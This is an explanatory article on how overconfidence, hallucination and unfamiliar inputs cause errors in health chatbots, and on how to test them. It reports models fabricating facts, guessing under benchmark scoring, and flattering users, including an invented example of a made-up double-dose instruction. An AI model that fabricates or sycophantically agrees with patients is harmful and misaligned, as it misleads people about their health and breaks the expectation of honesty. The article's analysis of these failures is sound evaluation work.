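# Model-induced faults in health dialogue systems: overconfidence, hallucination and out-of-distribution inputs

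## Faults, failures and harm in a clinical conversational agent

A clinical conversational agent is a computer system that converses with patients or clinicians about health, in speech or in writing. People use these agents to check symptoms, understand test results or keep up with their medicines, and hospitals use them to call patients after an operation. The idea goes back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords and turning the user's own words into questions. Later agents performed narrower tasks with more complex software. Many of the newest use a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word.

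Mistakes by these systems can injure people. Engineers have long experience with mistakes that start in a microphone or a confusing screen, but mistakes can also start in the model itself, through overconfidence, hallucination (the fabrication of content) or poor handling of unfamiliar inputs. Tracing how one of these model defects reaches a patient requires knowing what happens to the patient's message inside the agent.

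### One message, two designs

A patient who had a cataract removed last week might report, "Since last night I keep getting flashes at the side of my eye." New flashes can be a sign of a torn or detaching retina, and a delay can cause the patient to lose sight.

The older design is the pipeline agent, a chain of separate components. Aftab's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), analyses one in service, an automated caller given the pseudonym Hinata that telephones cataract patients of several NHS trusts. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language-understanding component then assigns the text to one of a fixed list of intents (what the patient wants or is reporting) and extracts the details, known as slots. Such a component computes the probability of each intent *d* given the words of the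 sentence, P(*d* | x₁, …, xₙ), and keeps the most probable one. If a patient mentions flashing lights, the result might be "report symptom" with a score of 0.93, and "flashing lights" in the symptom slot.

A dialogue manager adds the understanding component's output to its running record of the call and selects the next action, in this case a question about the next symptom. Hinata covers five symptoms: significant redness, severe pain, visual disturbance, new floaters and flashing lights. A response generator typically fills in a human-written template, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. At the end of the call, the record determines whether the patient goes back to the hospital for review. If the understanding component's score falls below a set threshold during the call, a clinical supervisor checks the conversation.

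The same sentence takes another route through an agent built around a large language model. The software places the developer's instructions, the earlier turns and perhaps some medical records or retrieved documents in front of the message, and passes the whole text to one model. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. If *x* stands for everything in front of the reply and y₁, …, yₘ for its tokens, the probability of the reply is the product of the steps:

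P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

One model thus interprets messages, tracks the conversation and words the replies. It copes much better with unforeseen phrasing and can respond to questions outside the five symptoms. However, a pipeline agent can log the transcript, the intent, the score and the action that followed, whereas the language model leaves assessors no such record of what happens between message and reply. Its token probabilities measure how likely a wording is, not how likely the advice is to be correct.

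Real systems often mix the designs. Many pipelines already use transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to classify intents, and a voice agent may feed a speech recogniser's output to a language model.

### What is in use in 2026

The largest deployment is a general chatbot, ChatGPT. More than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January the company's figure was 230 million, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health as users ask millions of medical questions weekly* (2026). These are the developer's own counts, and they include people who want help with an exercise routine or an appointment as well as people with symptoms. Even so, if one in every 100,000 of them acted on a dangerous reply, that would be 3,000 people a week.

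OpenAI first offered a separate space for health conversations, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The July release, for adults in the United States, lets users link Apple Health and their medical records and draw on them anywhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI made the change because it found that, among people with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. An assessment that covers only the product with "health" in its name would therefore miss most of the use. The company also warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace professional care.

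Apple followed in November 2026 with a research app, developed with the clinical AI company OpenEvidence and open to up to 200,000 people in the United States. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the app answers only from trusted medical research. TechRadar's *Apple launches first-of-its-kind AI health app* reports that replies link to peer-reviewed papers and that the app has a disclaimer that it does not provide medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. Users can check an answer against the linked paper, but a link does not guarantee that the answer follows from the paper.

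In November 2026, OpenAI improved the clinical answers in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for clinicians, and added plugins and agents that operate other healthcare software, according to *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. If the model makes a mistake, such an agent could act on it in another program, possibly before a person has read it. Automated calls such as Hinata's take over routine follow-up from nurses and optometrists. Aftab's description of the service gives no call volumes, so its scale is unknown.

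### From fault to harm

Safety engineering has separate terms for what people usually just call "an error". A short exchange with a voice assistant illustrates the differences. A patient asks how many Benazepril to take, and the assistant answers that the adult dose of Benadryl is 50 mg. Benazepril is a prescription drug for high blood pressure, and Benadryl is an antihistamine. Aftab credits the exchange to *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018). In that study, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave participants medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and asked them what they would do based on the answer.

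| Term | Meaning | In the Benazepril exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A latent defect in a component that may cause a failure | The speech recogniser gives too little weight to a drug name that sounds like a commoner one |
| Failure | The event in which a component or system does not do what it should | The transcript does not match what the patient said |
| Failure mode | The observable way in which it fails | A similar-sounding word takes the place of the right one |
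| Hazard | A potential source of harm to a patient | The patient has a dose for the wrong drug |
| Harm | Injury to the patient | Blood pressure goes untreated, or the patient suffers side effects of a drug that nobody prescribed |

On this reading, every component after the speech recogniser works correctly. The understanding component identifies a question about a dose, with "Benadryl" in the drug slot. The dialogue manager selects the right action, and the response generator words it properly. The answer may even be accurate about Benadryl. A reviewer who checked it against a pharmacy reference, without the patient's original words, would pass it.

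The table rests on an assumption about where the fault lies, and Aftab is inconsistent about this. One passage of the thesis treats the mix-up as a substitution by the speech recogniser. A later table of example dialogues classifies it as an understanding error, which would mean that the transcript was right and the next component extracted the wrong drug. The patient hears the same reply either way, but a recognition error calls for better recognition of drug names, while an understanding error calls for better slot extraction. Only the intermediate transcript can show which error occurred, and there is no such transcript when the patient types the question to a large language model.

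A fault does not have to end in harm. Aftab distinguishes preventive controls, which stop a fault from causing a failure, from mitigating controls, which stop a failure from harming someone. Training the recogniser on drug names would be a preventive control. Having the agent repeat the drug's name and purpose before it gives a dose ("Benadryl, for allergies, is that right?") would be a mitigating control, because the patient could catch the substitution. The Hinata analysis recommends this kind of explicit confirmation for critical symptoms. A pharmacist's question about what the tablets are for is also a mitigating control.

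Designers rely heavily on that human check. The chief technology officer whom Aftab interviewed about Hinata called a person in the loop the ultimate fallback. But people tend to trust an automated system's output over their own judgement (automation bias), and the Hinata analysis traced two failure modes to the clinical supervisor. Human review lowers the risk, but how much it does so has to be measured.

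### The York classification of faults

Aftab sorts the failures of clinical agents by whether they arise in the software, the hardware, the user or the environment. The scheme comes from SHEL, a model of human-machine systems long used in aviation safety. Aftab further divides the software failures by pipeline component. A separate table lists two groups of faults that machine learning contributes.

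Data-induced faults are defects in the training data or in the input the model receives. A training set may be unrepresentative, lacking the accents, background noise or medical vocabulary of the patients who will call. It may also have class imbalance. If 990 of 1,000 training sentences report dry eyes and 10 report flashes, a classifier that always answered "dry eyes" would be right 99% of the time but would miss every report of flashes, a possible sign of retinal detachment. Labelling errors occur when an annotator marks a sentence with the wrong intent, and the model learns the mistake. Aftab also places out-of-distribution inputs in this group, meaning messages unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may assign these to the nearest category it has.

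Model-induced faults come from the model's architecture, its training or the way developers deploy it. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, noise included, and fails when a patient phrases the same complaint a little differently. Miscalibrated confidence means that the score attached to an answer does not match the chance that the answer is right. The danger is a wrong answer with a high score, which a threshold like Hinata's will let through. In error propagation, the last entry, one misheard word leads to a wrong intent and then to a wrong action. It fits poorly in this group because Aftab describes it as a fault of the pipelined design, and the Benazepril exchange shows it happening where no later component has a defect.

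Aftab drew this scheme from the literature and revised it while analysing three smaller systems, built for the thesis, and then Hinata. The supervisor's role in Hinata led to a new category for human reviewers. In the Hinata analysis, most of the failures that could lead to a clinical hazard began in intent classification or slot extraction. The analysis applied a set of guide words to the design, so it shows where failures could start but not how often they did. Three people, one technical and two clinical, judged the hazards for Hinata realistic, but Aftab treats such feedback as only indicative, and no patients took part.

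A more serious limit is that the classification covers pipeline agents with a defined task, and Aftab writes that it may not fully cover other architectures such as large language models. Aftab thinks the broad categories (failures of understanding, of decision, of response) should still apply, but with different causes. The table of machine-learning faults does not include hallucination. The thesis leaves it to future work, along with prompt injection, in which text in the input overrides the developer's instructions. The omission is understandable because template-based responses leave little room for fabricated content.

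### Three faults of the model

Two changes make the York scheme fit agents built around a language model. The first adds hallucination to the model-induced faults. The second treats an unfamiliar input as a trigger rather than a fault, since a fault is a defect in a component. When a patient uses a dialect word or mentions a drug that came on the market last month, the fault is the model's failure to recognise the message as unfamiliar, which leads the system to handle it as routine. Aftab's table comes close to this by describing what the model does with such queries, which are "not detected or forced into in-domain classes".

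More training data reduces the number of unfamiliar messages, but it is not a complete remedy because no training set will contain everything that patients say. Developers can therefore be asked to test, before release, whether the system flags messages unlike those in its training set. Class imbalance, overfitting and similar training problems are still relevant as earlier causes of the defect.

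Overconfidence means that a model's scores or wording convey more confidence than its share of correct answers justifies. Hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by either its sources or the conversation. The out-of-distribution fault is that a model treats a message unlike those in its training and testing as though it were one of them. Strictly, a fabricated sentence is a failure, because it can be observed, and the fault is the model's tendency to produce such sentences, but "hallucination" is commonly used for both.

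A single reply can involve overconfidence, hallucination and a mishandled out-of-distribution input. In an invented example, a patient writes to a chatbot, "They switched my benazepril to the new once-a-week tablet. I missed Sunday's, should I take two?" The tablet reached pharmacies after the model's training ended. The chatbot says yes, the manufacturer recommends a double dose within 48 hours of a missed weekly tablet, and this is safe. No such recommendation exists, so the reply contains a hallucination. It is also overconfident, because it expresses no doubt even though the model had no information about the tablet. The tablet was out of distribution, but the model responded as if its training data covered the product. It should have asked for the tablet's name or referred the patient to a pharmacist.

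Removing one of these faults would not remove the others. If the reply began with "I am not certain, but", it would still contain the made-up recommendation. Even without that recommendation, it could still advise two tablets by following the pattern of some other drug.

A pipeline agent would go wrong on the same message in a different way. Its list of intents has no entry for weekly tablets, so the classifier might label the message "missed dose" with a score of 0.95, and the agent would send the pharmacist-approved template for daily tablets. That reply contains no fabrication, but the classifier is still overconfident about an input it fails to recognise, and the patient gets instructions for a different medicine.

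## Why language models give confident wrong answers

Both kinds of agent failed on the question about the weekly tablet, but for different reasons. The pipeline classifier's error comes from the arithmetic of its last step, while the language model's error builds up over several stages of training.

### A classifier must pick from its list

An intent classifier finishes with a raw score, or logit, for each intent on its list. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With three intents and scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of intent *k* is

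P(*k*) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose an eye clinic's agent has three intents. One patient reports flashing lights, a complaint that the training data covered well. Another calls to say, "My grandson has drunk my eye drops," and nothing in the training data resembles that. In this invented example the raw scores are far apart, yet the probabilities are the same:

| Intent | Score, flashing lights | Score, swallowed drops | Probability in both cases |
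|---|---|---|---|
| Report a symptom | 14 | 4 | 93.6% |
| Ask about eye drops | 11 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Change an appointment | 10 | 0 | 1.7% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Every score for the second call is 10 lower, and the 10 cancels in the division. The 93.6% is therefore an estimate of how likely this intent is, assuming the message belongs to one of the three. It doesn't measure whether that assumption is true. A 90% threshold would let both calls through, and the agent would ask the second caller about the next eye symptom.

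A threshold catches unfamiliar messages that leave the three scores close together, because the top probability can then fall as low as 33.3%. Developers can also add a fourth class, "something else", but it works best for the kinds of message they collected as examples. In this example, low raw scores would show that the second call is unfamiliar. But a network can also assign high raw scores to inputs unlike any in its training data, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs needs to be tested separately.

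Softmax explains the out-of-distribution fault in a pipeline agent and the high score that comes with it, but it does not explain fabrication. A large language model also applies softmax over its whole vocabulary at every token, but it can use that vocabulary to say "I don't know", and training determines how likely it is to do so.

### Facts that appear once in training

The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model by adjusting the model until it gives the highest probability it can to a very large body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model will make false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times to give Adam Kalai's date of birth only if known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because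 he was born in the autumn.

The argument runs through a yes/no test. An examiner mixes valid statements from the training distribution with an equal number of errors picked at random, and the test-taker has to label each one valid or not. Any language model can take this test without extra training. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

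error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at that cut-off.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, while the statement's share of the test is only half of 1/|E|. The mistake is therefore at least twice as common in generated text as in the test. If the model rejects a true statement, it has put too little probability on something in the training text. A model with a small δ must then have put about the missing amount on other low-scoring statements, nearly all of which are errors. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

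A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model fails the test 10% of the time and δ is 1%, at least 18.5% of its replies about birthdays will be wrong.

A model can recognise misspelt words that were not in its training text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method of using the items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

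The exact bound subtracts a correction for training set size, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points. With one million, it is about 12, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to under 8%.

In medicine, this argument suggests that errors are more likely on facts that appear rarely or never in the training data. Standard drugs for high blood pressure appear in thousands of documents, an interaction known from a single case report may appear once, and instructions for a tablet launched after training do not appear at all. But the share of facts that appear only once cannot directly predict a medical error rate, because medical facts are not arbitrary in the way birthdays are. For instance, drugs whose names end in "-pril" belong to one class of blood-pressure medicines. Such a pattern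 helps a model answer many questions but misleads it when a new product is an exception.

The theory does not easily explain invented references. Published papers are usually mentioned many times, in CVs, on web pages and in other papers, so the one-off rule would predict few errors, yet models have often made references up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain mistakes in counting letters in a similar way, since models process tokens rather than single letters.

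The assumption that training data contains no errors also needs care in a clinical setting. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework behind this work, a fact is anything the source documents could contain. By that standard, a withdrawn dosing recommendation is still a fact. The later version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further.

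The pretraining argument explains hallucination in base models well. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training text as a further source of error but do not analyse them. They also stress that the result applies only to base models, since a system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relays a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof constructs a "ground truth" function that differs from the model's output on at least one question, however much training the model has had. But it allows exactly one correct output per question, so if the correct output is a dose, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web summary of its 2025 paper, argues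 that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. A definition that doesn't count abstention as hallucination is more useful for patient safety, since an agent that refers a patient to a pharmacist has not fabricated anything. The proof does show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not how often a model will be wrong about medicines.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage developers from training models to abstain more, even if doing so would prevent confident wrong answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always scores higher on average. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could still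 rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At confidence *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 60% confidence, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.)

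The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, with 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, and got 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong. The scores below follow from those figures:

| Points per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstaining |
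|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

A leaderboard without penalties ranks o4-mini first, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. That ranking is close to useless for a patient-facing agent. However, neither model was told about a penalty, so the lower rows show how these answers would score under those rules, not how the models would behave if they were told about them.

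One sentence in the prompt telling GPT-5-mini to give its best guess reduced its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5% and raised its wrong answers to 76.7%. A developer could cause the same effect by telling a health chatbot to always give a helpful answer, so any safety assessment of the model should cover its instructions.

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the scoring rule stated in the question. All four abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. This is a form of overconfidence relevant to patients, in which a model gives answers it should have withheld, regardless of the confidence it states.

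A simple safeguard reduced the problem. The model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.18 to 0.30. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who measured only accuracy would probably have dropped it.

None of this proves that benchmarks made the models overconfident. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and blaming the field's shared tests is convenient for a developer. Experiments that change the reward during training are better evidence. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2%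 of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

Even with this improvement, about 27 of every 100 questions still get a wrong answer. The reward rule was also unusual, because a model that abstained every time would earn the full reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with smaller rewards for abstaining, in which moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Together, the two studies make it likely that rewards are a cause of guessing that developers can change. Neither shows how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from leaderboards.

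*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about incentives but gives it a smaller role. It argues that limits of computation and flaws in the data guarantee some hallucination, which grading then makes worse. The disagreement again depends on whether abstaining counts as failure.

The grading account explains overconfidence and why fabrication persists after later training, but it fits medical conversation less well. Its three outcomes (correct, wrong, "I don't know") leave out the clarifying question, which is often the best reply to a patient. It also gives every error on a question the same penalty, although a doubled dose can do far more harm than a wrong clinic address.

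### Training on human ratings

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

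Reinforcement learning seems to worsen calibration, but the best-known evidence is old. In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, using multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for options A to D matched the share of correct answers well before the training and less well afterwards. GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, and a multiple-choice exam is very different from a conversation about symptoms, so the result is a reason to test current models but not an estimate of how they behave.

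Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated, meaning that it should no longer reproduce the statistics of its training text, which would include guessing at birthdays. They do not mean that its stated confidence should be unreliable. A clinical agent can abstain far more often than its training text does and still be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

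Preference training can also reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If a patient writes "two tablets should be fine, shouldn't they?", a sycophantic model may agree even if that dose is unsafe. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported that human raters, and the models trained to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written reply that supported a user's mistaken view to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company traced part of the change to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

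Raters may also favour replies that are long and sound certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* predicts that, if they do, training on their ratings will push a model towards detailed fabrication. It also argues that using another language model as the judge makes this worse. Kalai and colleagues provide some support for this second claim, noting that such judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers to mathematics problems as correct.

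Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of confident wording and of agreement with a patient's mistake. The size of the effect in current products is harder to determine. The four models that scored below zero had been through several kinds of training, and the test could not separate their effects. A clean comparison would ask one model the same questions before and after preference training. Developers can do this with their own models, but outsiders need both versions to be public.

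### Inside the network

Interpretability research looks inside the trained network for the mechanism that determines whether it answers or declines. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, made up of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features that lead the model to decline a question for lack of information were active by default. When a prompt named a famous person, "known entity" features suppressed these default features and the model answered.

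The model can fabricate an answer when a name is familiar enough to turn off the refusal but the model has little other information about that person. The researchers also activated the known-entity features artificially while asking about an unfamiliar name, and the model made up an answer, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that these features turn off the refusal.

The weekly benazepril tablet fits the pattern, since the familiar drug name could suppress a refusal that the unfamiliar weekly form should have triggered. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used one model and mostly the names of people. The mechanism would link hallucination to near out-of-distribution inputs, which combine familiar words with an unfamiliar subject. It does not establish what share of fabrications begins this way, and it explains little about errors of reasoning.

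Other work suggests that a network often contains information about its own errors that its output does not show. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.591, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe reached 0.794. Probes did better in most comparisons, but for Gemma3-12B on the same questions, a measure based on raw token scores reached 0.790 and the best probe 0.733. Probes usually worked best on layers in the middle of the network, but the researchers had no principled way to choose the best layer in advance.

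A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so only the developer could use such a probe. But if the internal signal is there, a model may give a confident wrong answer even when its network contains some sign of trouble.

### A false statement in the prompt

A well-trained model can still give a wrong answer because of text in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this by asking Qwen2.5-7B who is president of the United States. With no other text in the prompt, the model's top token was "Joe", for Joe Biden, which was correct when the model was trained. The token had a raw score of 30.62. When the researchers added a false claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named him instead, and the score of its top token rose to 45.28.

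The false sentence made the model more confident in its next token. When softmax is applied to the five highest-scoring tokens in each case, the top token has a probability of about 98.4% without the false sentence and more than 99.99% with it. When the added text was only an instruction to think about who had won, the top token was "I", the start of a more cautious reply, with a probability of about 87%.

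To test more than one example, the researchers took 3,000 questions with supporting passages from two public collections and had another language model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and the Arabic-centred Fanar1-9b) answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the false one. When given the false passages, the models gave consistently wrong answers to most questions.

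The test also measured how much evidence lay behind each token. For the *K* highest-scoring tokens, with raw scores a₁ to a_K, the researchers defined epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) as

*K* / ((a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1))

so that higher raw scores mean lower uncertainty. In the eye-clinic example this gives 3/38, or 0.08, for the flashing lights and 3/8, or 0.38, for the swallowed drops, although softmax gave both calls the same probabilities. One would hope for a similar rise when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it saw the false passage. Uncertainty stayed low or fell, most sharply in Gemma3-12B.

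Correct passages lowered uncertainty too, so an assessor cannot tell from a low value whether the model relied on a good document or a bad one. The measure therefore cannot provide this check for retrieval systems, which need it because they give the model documents to answer from.

It is debatable whether the model is at fault here. Developers of retrieval systems want a model to follow the supplied document even when it conflicts with the training data, because the document may be newer. A model that ignored the latest drug label would also be dangerous. However, the three models showed no drop in confidence when the two sources conflicted. These models are small and were tested on general knowledge questions, so the size of the effect in a large medical system is unknown.

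False information can enter a clinical agent's context in many ways. A linked record may list a dose that the doctor has since changed, or a patient may misremember the advice from the last appointment. The agent's own replies also become context for later turns, so one fabricated statement can lead to another. An evaluation that supplies only accurate records and one question at a time would miss all of these problems.

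## Designing a test that isolates the model

Assessors cannot tell from a wrong reply alone what caused a clinical agent's error. The model may have made up a dose, the software may have retrieved an old leaflet, or the patient may have given the wrong date three turns earlier. Assessors can tell these causes apart only if they plan to save the exact prompt, the retrieved text and the intermediate outputs, which are hard to recover later.

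The procedure has six steps. The assessor states the intended use, chooses conversations, defines what counts as a correct reply, chooses graders, runs the test and then traces each failure to its cause.

### Intended use

A statement of intended use sets out who will talk to the agent, about what, in which language, with which records attached, and who checks the result. "Answers health questions" is too vague to test. An eye clinic could write, "Telephones English-speaking adults in the four weeks after routine cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms, and passes any positive answer to an optometrist on the same day." Testers can derive cases from that sentence, such as a patient who answers two questions at once or reports a symptom outside the five. They can also see from it that the most serious failure is a positive answer that never reaches the optometrist.

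### Choosing the conversations

| Format | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Medical knowledge, marked against one agreed answer | Whether the model asks for missing facts, since the question supplies them all |
| Single patient messages | How the model copes with everyday wording and missing details in one reply | Errors that build up over a conversation |
| Scripted dialogues | How the model uses earlier turns, with the same words for every model | The effect of the model's own questions, since the patient's lines are fixed |
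| Simulated patients | Which questions the model asks, what it misses and when it stops | Whether real patients would answer that way |
| Real transcripts | The wording and misunderstandings of actual use | What the patient would have done after a different reply, and often the right answer |

Exam questions are easy to mark, but they are the weakest guide to how a patient-facing agent will perform because they already include the patient's history. A real patient may not mention taking a blood thinner unless the agent asks.

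Models tend to do worse when they have to collect the facts themselves. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu et al., 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, CRAFT-MD, in which models performed worse in simulated conversations with patients than on written case summaries. A similar drop occurs outside medicine. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce gave 15 models the information for tasks such as coding and mathematics in pieces, over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received a complete instruction. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces in one message, so it came mainly from spreading the information over several turns rather than from rewording it. The models often committed to an answer too early and then stuck with it.

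Those models are now old, so the size of the drop may have changed. An assessor can measure the current drop by giving the agent the same case twice, once as a full summary and once spread over several turns.

AIPatient Arena, published in June 2026, tests whole consultations. Niu and colleagues built simulated patients from the intensive-care records of 437 real patients. Each record became a network of symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and test results, which supplied the simulated patient's answers. The model under test played the doctor, asking one question at a time, up to a limit, and then writing a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. An AI grader scored the model on eight scales, each with a maximum of 5, and deducted points for failure patterns that physicians had defined in advance.

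The 12 models were polite and fluent but poor at taking a history. All scored at least 4.38 for professional conduct and 4.43 for questioning skills, but none scored above 3.32 for handling ambiguous answers or 3.02 for covering the relevant information. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 3.76, yet it omitted the patient's past medical history in about 93% of cases. Nearly every model failed to follow up uncertain answers in more than 90% of cases. A test of single messages could not have detected either problem.

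The rates call for caution because the limit on questions may explain some of the missing history, and intensive-care patients are very different from people who use a symptom checker at home. The human check is also hard to interpret, because Niu and colleagues do not make clear whether the experts were rating the consultations or the automated grading. Five experts reviewed each of 120 consultations by four of the models, and median satisfaction was above 4.2 out of 5 throughout. If they were rating the consultations, they were far more generous than the automated grader, which gave those four models between 2.63 and 2.87 for diagnosis.

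### Fixing what counts as a correct reply

Unlike an exam question with one right answer, a conversation can have many acceptable replies, so tests usually score replies with a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that a reply either meets or does not.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, and OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that models generated most of the conversations. The model under test writes only the next reply, so HealthBench resembles a scripted dialogue more than a consultation.

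A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. In a hypothetical rubric for a patient with new flashes after cataract surgery, a reply earns 10 points for urging a same-day eye examination and 5 for asking about a shadow across the vision, and loses 8 for calling the flashes harmless. A reply that only urges the examination earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%.

HealthBench also reports a worst-of-several-runs score, for which the model answers the same conversation several times and only the lowest score counts. This suits safety testing because a patient sees one reply, which may be the bad one. If a model gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time, ten runs have about a 40% chance of catching one, compared with 5% for a single run. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average.

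In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' own tasks. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third of the examples came from their attempts to find weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, and doctors with unlimited time and web access 43.7.

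OpenAI wrote this test and ran it on its own models. According to the review in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), GPT-5.4 was also the grader. The score averages eight replies, so an occasional dangerous one has little effect. The product and the bare model scored 11 points apart, so anyone assessing an agent cannot use a result for one in place of the other.

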